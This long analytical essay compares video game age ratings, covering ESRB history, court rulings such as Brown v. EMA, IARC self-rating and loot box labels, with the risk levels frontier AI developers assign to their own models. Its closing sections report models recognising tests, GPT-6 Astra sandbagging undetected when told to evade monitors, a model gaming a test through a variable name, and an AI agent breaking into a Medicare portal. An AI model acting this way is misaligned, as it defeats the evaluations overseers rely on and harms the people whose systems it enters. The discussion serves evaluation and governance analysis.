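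The industry had founded the ESRB to satisfy legislators, but its voluntary ratings made the laws harder to defend because they gave judges an example of a less restrictive measure. An appeals court told Illinois that it could have made parents more aware of the ratings, and courts in Michigan and Louisiana made similar suggestions. When California appealed, Judge Consuelo Callahan named "the improved ESRB rating system" among the alternatives, in a passage quoted by the Entertainment Software Association (2024).

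### Laws that adopt a private body's ratings

A law that punishes people on the basis of a private body's ratings lets that body decide what is legal. This problem first came up with films. In July 1970 a couple in Kenosha, Wisconsin, took their children and three of the children's friends to see the R-rated concert film Woodstock. A city ordinance forbade cinemas to admit anyone under 18 to an R-rated film without a parent, guardian or spouse. The cinema turned the young people away because they had no birth certificates to prove who their parents were.

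The family sued, and in *Engdahl v. City of Kenosha, Wisconsin* (1970), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin stopped the city from enforcing the ordinance while the case continued. The film industry's association decided which films were off limits, and the city admitted that it did not know what standards the association used, if any. Citizens could ask a local board to change a rating, but the judge thought this put the burden on the wrong side, because a censor has to prove that a film lacks protection.

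Minnesota made the same mistake with games in 2006. Its law, which was unusual in fining the child instead of the shop, set a penalty of up to $25 for anyone under 17 who knowingly bought or rented a game rated Mature or Adults Only. In *Entertainment Software Ass'n v. Hatch* (2006), the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota called the ESRB "a private body with no duty to answer to the public". Publishers could appeal a rating, but neither the state nor the public could. Minnesota also could not show what training the raters had or whether different panels would reach the same result. The ESRB had deliberately kept its criteria flexible, which is reasonable for advice to parents but makes the ratings a poor basis for a fine.

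Minnesota appealed and lost again. In *Entertainment Software Ass'n v. Swanson* (2008), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit ruled only that the evidence of harm was too weak. It expressly left open the question of private ratings, though people sometimes treat the decision as a ruling on them.

The rule against adopting private ratings is less settled than the free-speech rule because it rests on the decisions of two trial courts, one of them only preliminary. Cohen thought Congress could apparently let a private body set standards for games, because the Supreme Court had allowed Congress to delegate regulatory power to private bodies in other fields. A law with published criteria and a public right of appeal would answer at least some of the Minnesota court's objections.

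When legislators wrote their own definitions of a violent game, shops could hardly apply them. The Michigan court said that nobody could reasonably expect shop clerks to play every level of every game to find out whether the law covered it. A clerk can check an ESRB rating by looking at the box, but a law that relied on those ratings gave power to a private body.

A government board that rated games by criteria like the ESRB's "intense violence" would probably have lost in court too. Dallas had a board that classified films, and in Interstate Circuit v. Dallas (1968) the U.S. Supreme Court found its standards so vague that they gave the censor "a roving commission". The Court added that neither the aim of protecting children nor the choice to classify films rather than ban them excused the vagueness.

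### Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association

California's 2005 law avoided the problem of private ratings by defining the restricted games itself. It covered games in which a player could kill, maim, dismember or sexually assault an image of a human being. The game also had to appeal to a "deviant or morbid interest of minors", offend community standards of what suits minors, and lack serious value for them. The law banned selling or renting these games to anyone under 18, though parents, aunts and uncles could still give them to a child. It also required an "18" label on the package and set a fine of up to $1,000 for violations.

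The industry sued before California could enforce the law, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck it down 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011). Only five of the seven justices in the majority accepted the broad reasoning in Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion.

Scalia reasoned that games deserve the same protection as books and films because they also communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. A legislature cannot create a new category of unprotected speech because it thinks the speech does more harm than good. California had modeled its law on the New York law on sexual magazines, but the United States had no tradition of keeping violent stories from children. Hansel and Gretel, for example, kill their captor by baking her in an oven. He thought games differed from books only in their degree of interactivity, because readers of choose-your-own-adventure books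 had been deciding the plot since 1969.

California's law therefore had to pass strict scrutiny, and the state admitted that it could not show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to minors. Scalia wrote that the state's studies mostly found correlations and that the effects were tiny. In one study, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". The state's main expert, psychologist Craig Anderson, had testified that violent games had about the same effect as television violence. He also conceded that researchers had found the same effects from Bugs Bunny cartoons and Sonic the Hedgehog, a game rated for everyone.

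Scalia picked his examples to make the research look silly. The judges in the Minnesota appeal had taken similar research more seriously, finding "substantial support" for the view that violent games harm minors. They still ruled against the state but complained that the standard of proof might reflect "a refined estrangement from reality". The standard seems to have mattered more than the judges' opinion of the science. Under strict scrutiny, the government loses when the evidence is uncertain, as it was for games.

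The majority also found that the law covered both too little and too much. If violent entertainment was dangerous, California had no good reason to restrict games but not cartoons, or to let an uncle give a child a violent game. As a way to help parents, the law was too broad because it also applied to children whose parents did not mind them having violent games.

The ESRB mattered most in this part of the opinion. Scalia cited the FTC's finding that the game industry did better than the film and music industries at keeping restricted products from children. About 20 percent of the children in the FTC's test still managed to buy a Mature game, but he called this a "modest gap" that could hardly justify a law. He compared it with alcohol, which about 18 percent of retailers in one study illegally sold to minors. This comparison was a strong reply to the claim that only a law could protect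 children.

### The concurrence and the dissents

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that the law was invalid, but only because it was too vague. He doubted that killing a realistic character with one's own movements was much like reading about a murder in Crime and Punishment, and he wanted to leave room for a better-drafted law. He also criticised the majority for praising the voluntary system without mentioning that the industry had adopted it under threat of federal regulation. He warned that the ruling might largely remove that threat and that enforcement might then decline.

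Justice Clarence Thomas would have upheld the law. He argued that the founding generation gave parents complete authority over their children and would not have recognised a right to speak to children without going through their parents.

Justice Stephen Breyer applied strict scrutiny and thought the California law survived it. He considered the restriction modest because adults could still buy the games and children could still play them with a parent's help. He admitted that he could not say which researchers were right, but he would have deferred to the legislature because associations of paediatricians and psychologists had found a significant risk. He pointed out that one large chain still sold Mature games to nearly half of the children in the FTC's test. Like Alito, he expected the ruling to reduce the industry's incentive to police itself.

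Breyer's best argument was that a state could stop a shop from selling a 13-year-old boy a magazine with a picture of a nude woman, but not a game in which he tortures and kills a woman. That result is very odd, but it could also be a reason to doubt the older ruling on magazines.

### Why the ratings continued

The industry's lawyer called the decision a "categorical rejection" of regulating games by their content, according to Game Informer's *What's Next For Video Game Legislation?* (2011). Davis Wright Tremaine (2011), a law firm, expected it to end state and local attempts at such regulation. The decision removed nearly all the threat of a law against selling violent games to children. It did not settle whether a law could require companies to give buyers information, as Lieberman's 1994 bill would have done. That is a different legal question from a ban on sales, and the majority did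 not separately discuss California's labeling requirement.

The available figures do not show the decline that Alito and Breyer feared. Shops did as well in the FTC's 2012 survey as in the previous one, which the Mercatus Center dates to April 2011, two months before the ruling. Later figures come mainly from the ESRB's own audits. Several big online shops adopted ESRB ratings after 2011, including Google's app store in 2015 and the PlayStation Store in 2018. In a 2025 survey for the ESRB, 77 percent of parents whose children play games said they regularly check the rating before buying.

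This is puzzling if the threat of a statute was the only reason to have ratings. Once a statute is very unlikely, ratings can do little to make it less likely. The industry then has reason to keep them only if they bring in more than they cost, or if it still fears some other kind of law.

The ratings may give the industry legal protection. They had helped it win in court, and on the day of the ruling the ESRB (2011) welcomed the "validation" of its system. If the industry had abolished the ratings, the next state to pass a law could have argued that parents had no other help. This probably gave the industry some reason to keep them, but Scalia had said that California's failure to restrict other media was "alone enough" to defeat the law, so the industry would have had a good chance of winning without the ESRB.

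Political goodwill is another explanation. The law journal Fordham IPLJ (2017) wrote that the industry had tried to appease worried parents and legislators even though nobody had shown that games cause violence. As late as 2013, Representative Jim Matheson proposed fines of up to $5,000 for selling an unrated game, or for selling a Mature game to anyone under 17, according to GamesRadar's *Bill would legally enforce ESRB ratings*. The part about Mature games would almost certainly have failed in court, but a bill can still bring bad publicity. ProMarket later reported that regulators had turned to loot boxes, which are paid packages of random items in games, bringing new attention to the ESRB. Brown protects a game's content much more than the way a company charges for it.

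The law against deceptive advertising also still applied to the ratings, as EFF, a digital rights group, had argued in a brief in Brown. The FTC had enforced that law in the San Andreas case. The law gives publishers a reason to be honest about ratings, but it does not explain why they keep getting their games rated.

Commercial interest best explains why the industry kept the ESRB after the Supreme Court's 2011 ruling. Engadget's *The Lawbringer* (2010) argued that self-regulation was cheaper and more predictable for publishers than government rules, because a company does not want to spend heavily on a game and then fail an unclear official standard. That is mainly a reason to prefer the ESRB to a government board, which was unlikely after 2011. The console makers had a more lasting reason, because they wanted to sell violent games and still reassure families whether or not legislators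 threatened to act.

The online shops that joined after 2011 are the best evidence for this view, because no American law on violent games required them to join. Foreign rules may also have influenced them, since they use a shared questionnaire that produces ratings for other countries as well. The commercial benefit varies between businesses. Steam, which has no family console to protect, still operates without ESRB ratings.

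## Self-rating by questionnaire and the loot box label

The online shops that joined the rating system after 2011 use the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC), a system of self-rating by questionnaire, instead of the ESRB's panels. The rating bodies of North America, Europe, Germany and Brazil launched IARC in 2013.

### More games than people could watch

PEGI, the ESRB's counterpart in most of Europe, used to license about 1,500 games a year. It now licenses about that many a day, according to Better Internet for Kids' *Online meeting with PEGI 25th June 2026* (2026), the notes of a briefing for European child safety workers. The six ESRB raters that Game Developer described together rated at most 150 games a month. At that pace, 1,500 games a day would require about 1,800 raters.

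According to slides from the briefing by PEGI (2026), console makers' online stores carry tens of thousands of games and phone app stores carry hundreds of thousands. Platforms where users make the games hold several million. Many phone games also change continually, so even a careful rating can go out of date.

Google Play, the main app store for Android phones, started using IARC's system in 2015. Patricia Vance, who led both the ESRB and IARC, recalled that on the first day, and probably in the first hour, IARC rated more games than the ESRB had since 1994.

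### From answers to ratings

A developer can get to the questionnaire only by submitting a game or app to a participating store. The questions combine the criteria of all the member bodies and usually take a few minutes to answer. When the developer finishes, the software applies each body's rules to the same answers and immediately issues a rating for every region. It also issues content descriptors and "interactive elements", which are notices about features such as purchases or contact with other players.

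The shop then shows customers the rating for their region. For the phone game Guns of Glory, one set of answers produced an Everyone 10+ rating in the American Google Play shop and a PEGI rating of 7 in the Danish one. The developer also receives a certificate number that it can reuse in other participating shops.

Nobody at a rating body looks at the game before release. IARC's *FAQs* explains that the system is therefore for digital products, whose ratings are far easier to change than those on a printed box. The member bodies monitor ratings after release and send corrections to the shops electronically. Germany's USK says it reviews IARC ratings regularly and when users complain. Developers can also ask for a check, and may have to supply video or a copy of the game.

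IARC counts more than 19 million games and apps from over three million developers, but it does not publish how many ratings its members have corrected. Thorough checking would be expensive, since spending one hour on each of just 1 percent of those products would take about 95 people a full year.

Developers pay nothing for an IARC rating, while the shops pay a licence fee. Developers therefore can't pressure IARC by withholding money, but the shops could, and they have a reason to want a quick process that doesn't drive developers away.

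### The shops and the rating bodies

The table follows IARC's own list of milestones.

| Year | Shops and platforms that adopted IARC | Rating bodies that joined |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | – | ESRB, PEGI, Germany, Brazil |
| 2014 | Firefox Marketplace | – |
| 2015 | Google Play, Nintendo eShop | Australia |
| 2016 | Microsoft Store | – |
| 2017 | Oculus Store | South Korea |
| 2018 | PlayStation Store | – |
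| 2019 | Origin | – |
| 2021 | Google Stadia | – |
| 2022 | Amazon Luna, PICO Store | – |
| 2023 | Epic Games Store, Fortnite | Taiwan |
| 2024 | ONE store | Indonesia, Saudi Arabia |
| 2025 | Facebook Gaming | – |
| 2026 | YouTube Playables | – |

Some of these shops, such as Stadia, have since closed. Saudi Arabia's rating body began assigning ratings through the system only in 2026. In April 2026, Roblox (2026), a platform where users publish their own games, announced it would start moving to IARC ratings later that year. Several member bodies, including Australia's, belong to governments, so IARC is not purely an industry organisation.

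Apple and Steam have still not joined IARC. Steam lets publishers display a PEGI rating, and according to the notes of the June briefing, other shops are losing developers to Steam because it has fewer rules. IARC also rates apps that are not games, including AI chatbots on Google Play.

### Loot boxes

A loot box is a random reward that a player buys inside a game with real money, either directly or through a virtual currency. In a football game, for example, a player might buy a pack of cards without knowing which footballers it contains. Critics compare this to gambling and worry that children will overspend.

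Loot boxes are a harder test of an industry-run rating body than blood or swearing. A publisher loses little by labeling a violent game honestly, because it can still sell the game to adults. But loot boxes bring in money with each purchase, possibly for years, and a strict rating could cut off many of the buyers.

The ESRB at first declined to treat loot boxes as a rating matter. In October 2017 it said that they were not gambling, because the player always received something. In February 2018 Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked the ESRB to review its position. The ESRB announced a label for boxed games the same month and began assigning it in April. The label, "In-Game Purchases", did not distinguish loot boxes from items sold at a fixed price, such as a new costume.

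Hassan then asked the FTC to investigate, and the agency held a public workshop on loot boxes in August 2019. On 13 April 2020, the ESRB and PEGI announced a more specific label, "In-Game Purchases (Includes Random Items)". GameSpot's *ESRB Will Now Note When Games Have In-Game Purchases In Ratings* noted that governments around the world were considering or passing laws at the time. The ESRB avoided the term "loot box" because it might confuse parents and because random purchases also come as card packs and prize wheels.

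The label was much milder than some American legislators wanted. Xiao (2023), in *Beneath the label*, quotes a failed proposal for a bright red label warning of "gambling-like mechanisms which may be harmful or addictive". PEGI's original wording was "Paid Random Items", but PEGI soon dropped "Paid" without a new announcement.

The label disclosed loot boxes but did not change a game's age rating. *ESRB Introduces New Disclosure for Loot Boxes*, a summary by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, explains that interactive elements "do not influence a game's rating". A game with loot boxes could still be rated Everyone, while pretend gambling could raise a game's rating even if no money changed hands.

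### Xiao's tests of the label

Leon Xiao, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, checked whether games with loot boxes carried the label. He began by comparing the ESRB's labels with PEGI's. The two bodies defined loot boxes in effectively the same way, and whether a game sells random items is a matter of fact, so their labels should nearly always have agreed.

Xiao found 74 games that the ESRB, PEGI or both had labelled for loot boxes by late September 2022. Both had rated 66 of these, and *Beneath the label* reports that only one had applied the label to 40 of the 66, or 60.6 percent. The ESRB's label was missing in 35 of those 40 cases.

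These figures make the ESRB look worse than it was, because most of the disputed games came out before the label existed and the ESRB did not go back to add it. PEGI wrote to publishers twice a year inviting them to update old games. As a result, PEGI had labelled every annual FIFA football game from FIFA 15 to FIFA 22, while the ESRB had labelled only the last two. After Xiao removed the older games and a few special cases, the two bodies disagreed on 5 of 31 games, or 16.1 percent. He blamed the ESRB for four of these and PEGI for one. The ESRB admitted that it had missed Genshin Impact, a very popular role-playing game from 2020, but did not accept fault for the other three.

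Xiao found a much bigger problem on phones. He randomly selected 100 games from 173 that earlier studies had found to contain loot boxes, many of them among the highest-grossing. In January 2023, only 29 of the 100 carried the label on Google Play. He played the other 71 for up to an hour each and found loot boxes in every one.

Some developers may have misunderstood the question. Thirteen of the 100 games were "social casino" games, in which people pay to play imitation slot machines or poker, and only two of those had the label. But excluding them raises the labelled share only to 31 percent, so confusion about casino games explains very few of the missing labels. The sample does not show how well obscure games comply, though popular games are the ones most children are likely to encounter.

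In *Shopping around for loot box presence warning labels* (2023), Xiao repeated the test in four other shops. The rating bodies had seemingly suggested that shops with fewer products would do better.

| Shop | Games with loot boxes that carried the label | Year the shop adopted IARC |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 89.1% | 2016 |
| Sony | 70.3% | 2018 |
| Nintendo | 54.2% | 2015 |
| Google Play | 29.0% | 2015 |
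| Epic Games Store | 7.1% | 2023 |

The rating bodies were right about the console shops, though none reached the 95 percent that Xiao considered satisfactory. Epic is smaller than Google Play and did far worse. It had adopted IARC only that year, which probably explains part of its result. All five shops use the same questionnaire, so the large differences between them suggest that much depends on how each shop uses it.

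### The industry's reply

Vance replied to Xiao on behalf of both the ESRB and IARC. The loot box label came to Google Play only in February 2022, almost two years after boxed games got it, and IARC did not require it for games rated earlier. By that standard, IARC accepted that only three games were "legitimately missing" the label.

This reply is fair to the developers, who could not have answered a question they were never asked, but it does little for parents, who can't tell whether a game without the label has no loot boxes or merely has an old rating. Xiao also quickly found 11 unlabelled games released after February 2022 that most likely had loot boxes, including Diablo Immortal, whose publisher had kept it out of Belgium and the Netherlands because of their gambling rules. IARC said that many of the 11 had gone through the questionnaire before the label existed, but outsiders can't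 independently verify the submission dates.

Xiao complained to IARC about 84 unlabelled games, 71 from his sample and 13 others. By 31 January 2023, IARC had rejected five and said it had labelled the other 79. A few days later, Xiao could confirm 77 of those labels. This speed suggests that updating old ratings takes little effort, which makes IARC's refusal to update them routinely hard to defend. IARC also refused to label Roblox and Minecraft, where other users create much of the content. The ESRB told Xiao that nobody had ever complained to it about an inaccurate loot box label.

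A law might not have produced better labels, because enforcement seems to matter at least as much as whether a rule is voluntary. *Beneath the label* does cite earlier research in which 64 percent of British iPhone games with loot boxes followed Apple's rule to disclose the odds, compared with 95.6 percent in mainland China, where the law required disclosure. But Belgium tried to ban loot boxes under its gambling law in 2018, and 82 of its 100 top-earning iPhone games still sold them in mid-2022, according to *Non-compliance with and non-enforcement of UK loot box industry self-regulation*.

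### One set of answers for every country

The loot box label revealed a weakness of self-rating that boxed games mostly avoid. When the ESRB and PEGI each examine a boxed game, they can make different mistakes, and an outsider can find some of them by comparing the results. Under IARC, every region's rating comes from the same questionnaire answers, so adding a rating body adds local standards without another examination of the game. The American and Danish versions of Google Play matched exactly on which of Xiao's 100 games had the label, so a parent who checked both would have learned nothing from the second.

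A questionnaire also collects only what its writers thought to ask about. Raters watching a video may notice something new and troubling that no form mentions. With a questionnaire, somebody has to recognise the risk, write a question about it and put that question to everyone who has already answered. IARC did not put its loot box question to earlier respondents until an outsider gave it a list.

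Developers sometimes label games more accurately than rating bodies do, however. Genshin Impact carried the correct label on Google Play, where its developer had answered the questionnaire, while the ESRB's own rating for the game was wrong. A developer knows whether it sells loot boxes, so a questionnaire should produce accurate answers about them, which makes the poor results on Google Play more worrying.

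### The Genshin Impact settlement

The FTC took action over Genshin Impact in January 2025, about two years after the ESRB corrected the game's label. It alleged that the game's maker, Cognosphere, had mishandled children's data and used a confusing system of chance that hid the true cost of prizes. Claims Journal's *Video Game Maker Paying $20 Million in FTC Kid-Privacy Case* (2025) quotes the agency as saying the game deceived players into "spending hundreds of dollars on prizes".

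Cognosphere agreed to pay $20 million. ESRB's *A Kids Privacy Adventure* calls the settlement "groundbreaking" and says it also bars the company from selling loot boxes to children under 16 without a parent's consent. If the company sells loot boxes for virtual currency, it must also let players buy them directly with real money, so that they can see the price. In a statement reported by Android Authority (2025), the company said it would add age checks and explain its virtual currency and rewards more fully.

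A correct ESRB label would not have prevented most of this. Parents would have learned from it that the game sold random items, but not that a sought-after prize might cost hundreds of dollars. The settlement restricted sales to children, which the label was never meant to do. But the settlement binds only one company, so other publishers can keep selling loot boxes to 15-year-olds until the FTC or a legislature stops them.

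### Europe raises the age

PEGI went further than a label in 2026. Since June, it has given any newly submitted game with paid random items a rating of at least 16. In October it also began raising the ratings of existing digital games, including EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go, VGC reported in *EA Sports FC and Pokémon Go age ratings bumped to 16* (2026). PEGI's director, Dirk Bosmans, said this would keep ratings consistent over time, according to 焦生肉's *「ガチャ」入りゲームは16歳以上対象に…！欧州PEGI、既存作品も順次更新* (2026). The ESRB had declined to update existing games even to add a label.

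The European game industry founded PEGI, so the change is good evidence that an industry-run body can rate a profitable feature strictly. PEGI made the change even though, according to the briefing notes, academics had told it there was no hard evidence that loot boxes caused harm or led to gambling.

Germany acted before PEGI. It changed its youth protection law, and the USK adopted similar criteria in 2023. Lewis Silkin's *PEGI announces major update to age rating criteria* (2026) says these criteria raised the ratings of about one in three affected games. The German rules also allow a lower rating if a game switches spending off by default, so that a parent has to turn it on. Only one game did this in two years, apparently because publishers valued easy spending more than a lower age rating.

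The new criteria are reaching IARC more slowly, through a revised questionnaire that shops are introducing one by one. PEGI's staff may correct ratings by hand in the meantime. They can find older games with loot boxes because PEGI has records of them, but it has none on features that pressure children to return every day, which it also began rating in June. According to the notes, PEGI thinks self-regulation needs "some pressure from government" as well as support from the industry.

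## The risk levels AI developers assign to their own models

The nearest thing frontier AI has to a game rating is the risk level a developer assigns to its own model. Game developers who fill in IARC's questionnaire answer questions that rating bodies wrote, whereas AI developers both write and answer the questions. They usually publish the risk level in a system card, a long document released with a new model that describes how the company tested it.

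### The three frameworks

Of the developers' safety frameworks, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, looks the most like a rating scale. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement (a model's ability to speed up AI research). In each area, a model can reach the High threshold, the Critical threshold or neither. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, while a Critical capability could open up new ones. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

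The precautions OpenAI requires for a High rating vary by area. According to an outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in biology requires security controls and, before release, safeguards against misuse, while a High rating in self-improvement requires only security controls. The analysis also noted that OpenAI had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds.

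Anthropic's framework is harder to summarise because the company has moved away from a single scale. In 2023 it introduced numbered AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for models of a certain capability. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, covers those levels in an appendix. The main text is largely about Risk Reports, in which Anthropic makes a case, for each threat, about how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe.

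Anthropic still uses thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon of this kind. A model at CB-2 could in effect replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. For misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, Anthropic instead describes the risk in words, such as "low".

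Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, uses Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could pose a severe risk unless the company adds protections. Google runs early-warning tests to detect when a model is approaching one of these levels, and Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some protections before a model gets there. In April 2026, Google added another type of threshold in some areas, the Tracked Capability Level.

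| Developer | Risk areas | Levels | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | High, Critical | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Anthropic | Chemical and biological; automated AI research; misalignment | CB-1 and CB-2 for weapons, verdicts such as "low" for other risks | Blocking of dangerous requests, restricted access, Risk Reports |
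| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Critical and Tracked Capability Levels | Security against theft, limits on deployment |

The safeguards can also determine who gets to use a model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos, which is more permissive in those fields.

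### How OpenAI graded GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI documented its grading of GPT-6 Astra unusually well. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical grade, the first OpenAI had given to any model, and the company released Astra two days later. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also rated the model High in biology and chemistry and below High in self-improvement.

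A model is Critical in cyber if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity, without human help, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Neither condition includes a number, so someone has to judge how many systems count as "many".

OpenAI first tested Astra on standard benchmarks. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI warned that this score might be inflated, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and used a different one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and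 found two previously unknown flaws during the test.

Company experts then gave Astra real software to attack and supervised it for safety, but were not allowed to offer ideas. Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours, although the experts later found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the public version. Adapting the attack to the public version took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took less than 12 hours to exploit the core of a hardened operating system.

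An outside security company, Irregular, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI could have used this to argue for a lower grade, since the definition of Critical depends on hardened targets. That it chose the stricter grade is decent evidence that a developer does not always grade in its own favour. But the grade did not keep Astra off the market, so OpenAI had less to lose from it than a game publisher has from an Adults Only rating.

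OpenAI used four biology tests to assess whether a model could help a novice with laboratory work. It set the thresholds for three of them at about the 80th percentile of expert scores. For the fourth, which tested tacit knowledge, it based the threshold on the experts' most common answers.

| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
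| Published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra crossed three of the four thresholds, but it crossed the tacit knowledge threshold only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. This rule is sensible because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly. OpenAI called the High rating precautionary and said studies of people working in real laboratories might change it.

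The evidence that Astra is not Critical in biology is weaker. Astra scored below the threshold on all four relevant tests, but the thresholds were preliminary, and OpenAI said three were difficult to set. It based those three partly on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts. On the fourth test, which involves predicting how well altered viral shells will assemble, Astra scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600.

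OpenAI was also retiring two older tests. In one, the model had to pick out proteins that would bind to a target, and it was not told how many of the five candidates were correct. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred that there was only one, because a variable name in the test contained "single_true".

Astra found the cause of 32 of 41 real bugs that had each taken OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve. This was still below the company's threshold for the High level in self-improvement.

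OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, made a recommendation based on a confidential report about the safeguards. OpenAI's leadership then decided that the safeguards were good enough for release. The system card publicly summarizes the report but omits details that might help attackers.

On 17 November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and rated it High for self-improvement, so the earlier grade no longer applied to the company's best model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, praised OpenAI for "admitting this rather than dodging", but did not expect that the added monitoring would be enough when it mattered most.

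### Rewriting the criteria

A company that writes its own criteria can also change them. Anthropic did this in February 2026, when it gave up its best-known safety promise. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Version 3.0 of the policy no longer commits Anthropic to do this regardless of what its competitors do. It separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

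Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved ambiguous, because tests often could not show whether a model was safe or dangerous. Governments had done less than the company had hoped. The strictest safeguards were very hard for one company to achieve without the rest of the industry. In exchange, Anthropic promised regular Risk Reports, a public roadmap of safety goals and outside review in some circumstances.

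These are serious reasons. A developer that pauses alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead, which would make the world no safer. But this was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. The promise was always going to become much harder to keep once models became dangerous, which is when the public would need it most, and Anthropic withdrew it at about that time.

The policy then went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 in less than five months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. It also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, which is Anthropic's own model and therefore not an independent reviewer. Frequent revision is reasonable because models quickly outgrow the tests, but tracking whether models are becoming more dangerous requires a scale that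 stays the same for longer than a few months.

OpenAI also revised its criteria in April 2025. It moved persuasion out of its framework, saying it would handle that risk through other policies, and said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies. METR found that all twelve companies explained how they would update their policies, while eight set conditions for halting development.

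### Grades on different scales

The levels also mean different things at different companies. "Critical" is OpenAI's top grade, while Google DeepMind uses the word for all its main thresholds. Google added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own.

The ratings are most confusing for cyber capabilities. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra Critical. Anthropic's September 2026 system card says that Mythos 5.1 has the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company has released, but the card's executive summary reports this separately from the Responsible Scaling Policy evaluations and gives no cyber level. A hospital could learn almost nothing from the ratings about which model poses the greater risk to it.

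An outsider can give different models the same test. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy without deliberately planting a way to break in. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that AISI tested three OpenAI models on the network with their cyber safeguards switched off. Both Astra models solved it. Scores from such a test are easier to compare than risk levels, and AISI could run it on any developer's model if the developer gave it access. Several of the 2026 proposals for an industry body would go further and create a common scale.

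### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or it may hide what it can do. Either would make its risk look lower than it is.

Anthropic uses tools that read a model's internal activity to check whether the model is aware of being tested. An AI judge then scores how far this awareness influenced what the model did. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the judge concluded that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic barely estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The complaint is fair, because readers cannot correct for a bias without knowing its size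 and direction.

OpenAI's models have the same problem. The trade outlet Forkast reported that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found signs of test awareness in 41.1 percent of its GPT-6 Astra samples when the model was reasoning at length. That figure can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 43 percent because the two groups measured different things in different ways. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of test awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

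Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests, would be a worse problem. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could sandbag without being caught. These results come largely from experiments in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they are not evidence that Astra's published scores are false. Astra's Critical grade in cyber is safe from this objection because the model cannot fake a working attack on a browser, but a grade that rests on low scores, such as the finding that a model is not Critical in biology, is much more exposed to it.

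### The Medicare breach

Developers assign a risk level based on what they know at the time, so it matters how soon outsiders learn about later failures. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own using software, broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age reported in November 2026 that the Australian government was not told until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". Fortune reported that by mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June.

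OpenAI can disclose quickly when it wants to. It told the public within a day that it could not rule out a Critical capability in Astra. But that announcement, unlike the Medicare breach, made the company look powerful and careful.

Developers can change their risk ratings in response to reported failures. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its rating for catastrophic risk from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", because recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. The new rating still sounds reassuring, but the change was unflattering to Anthropic.

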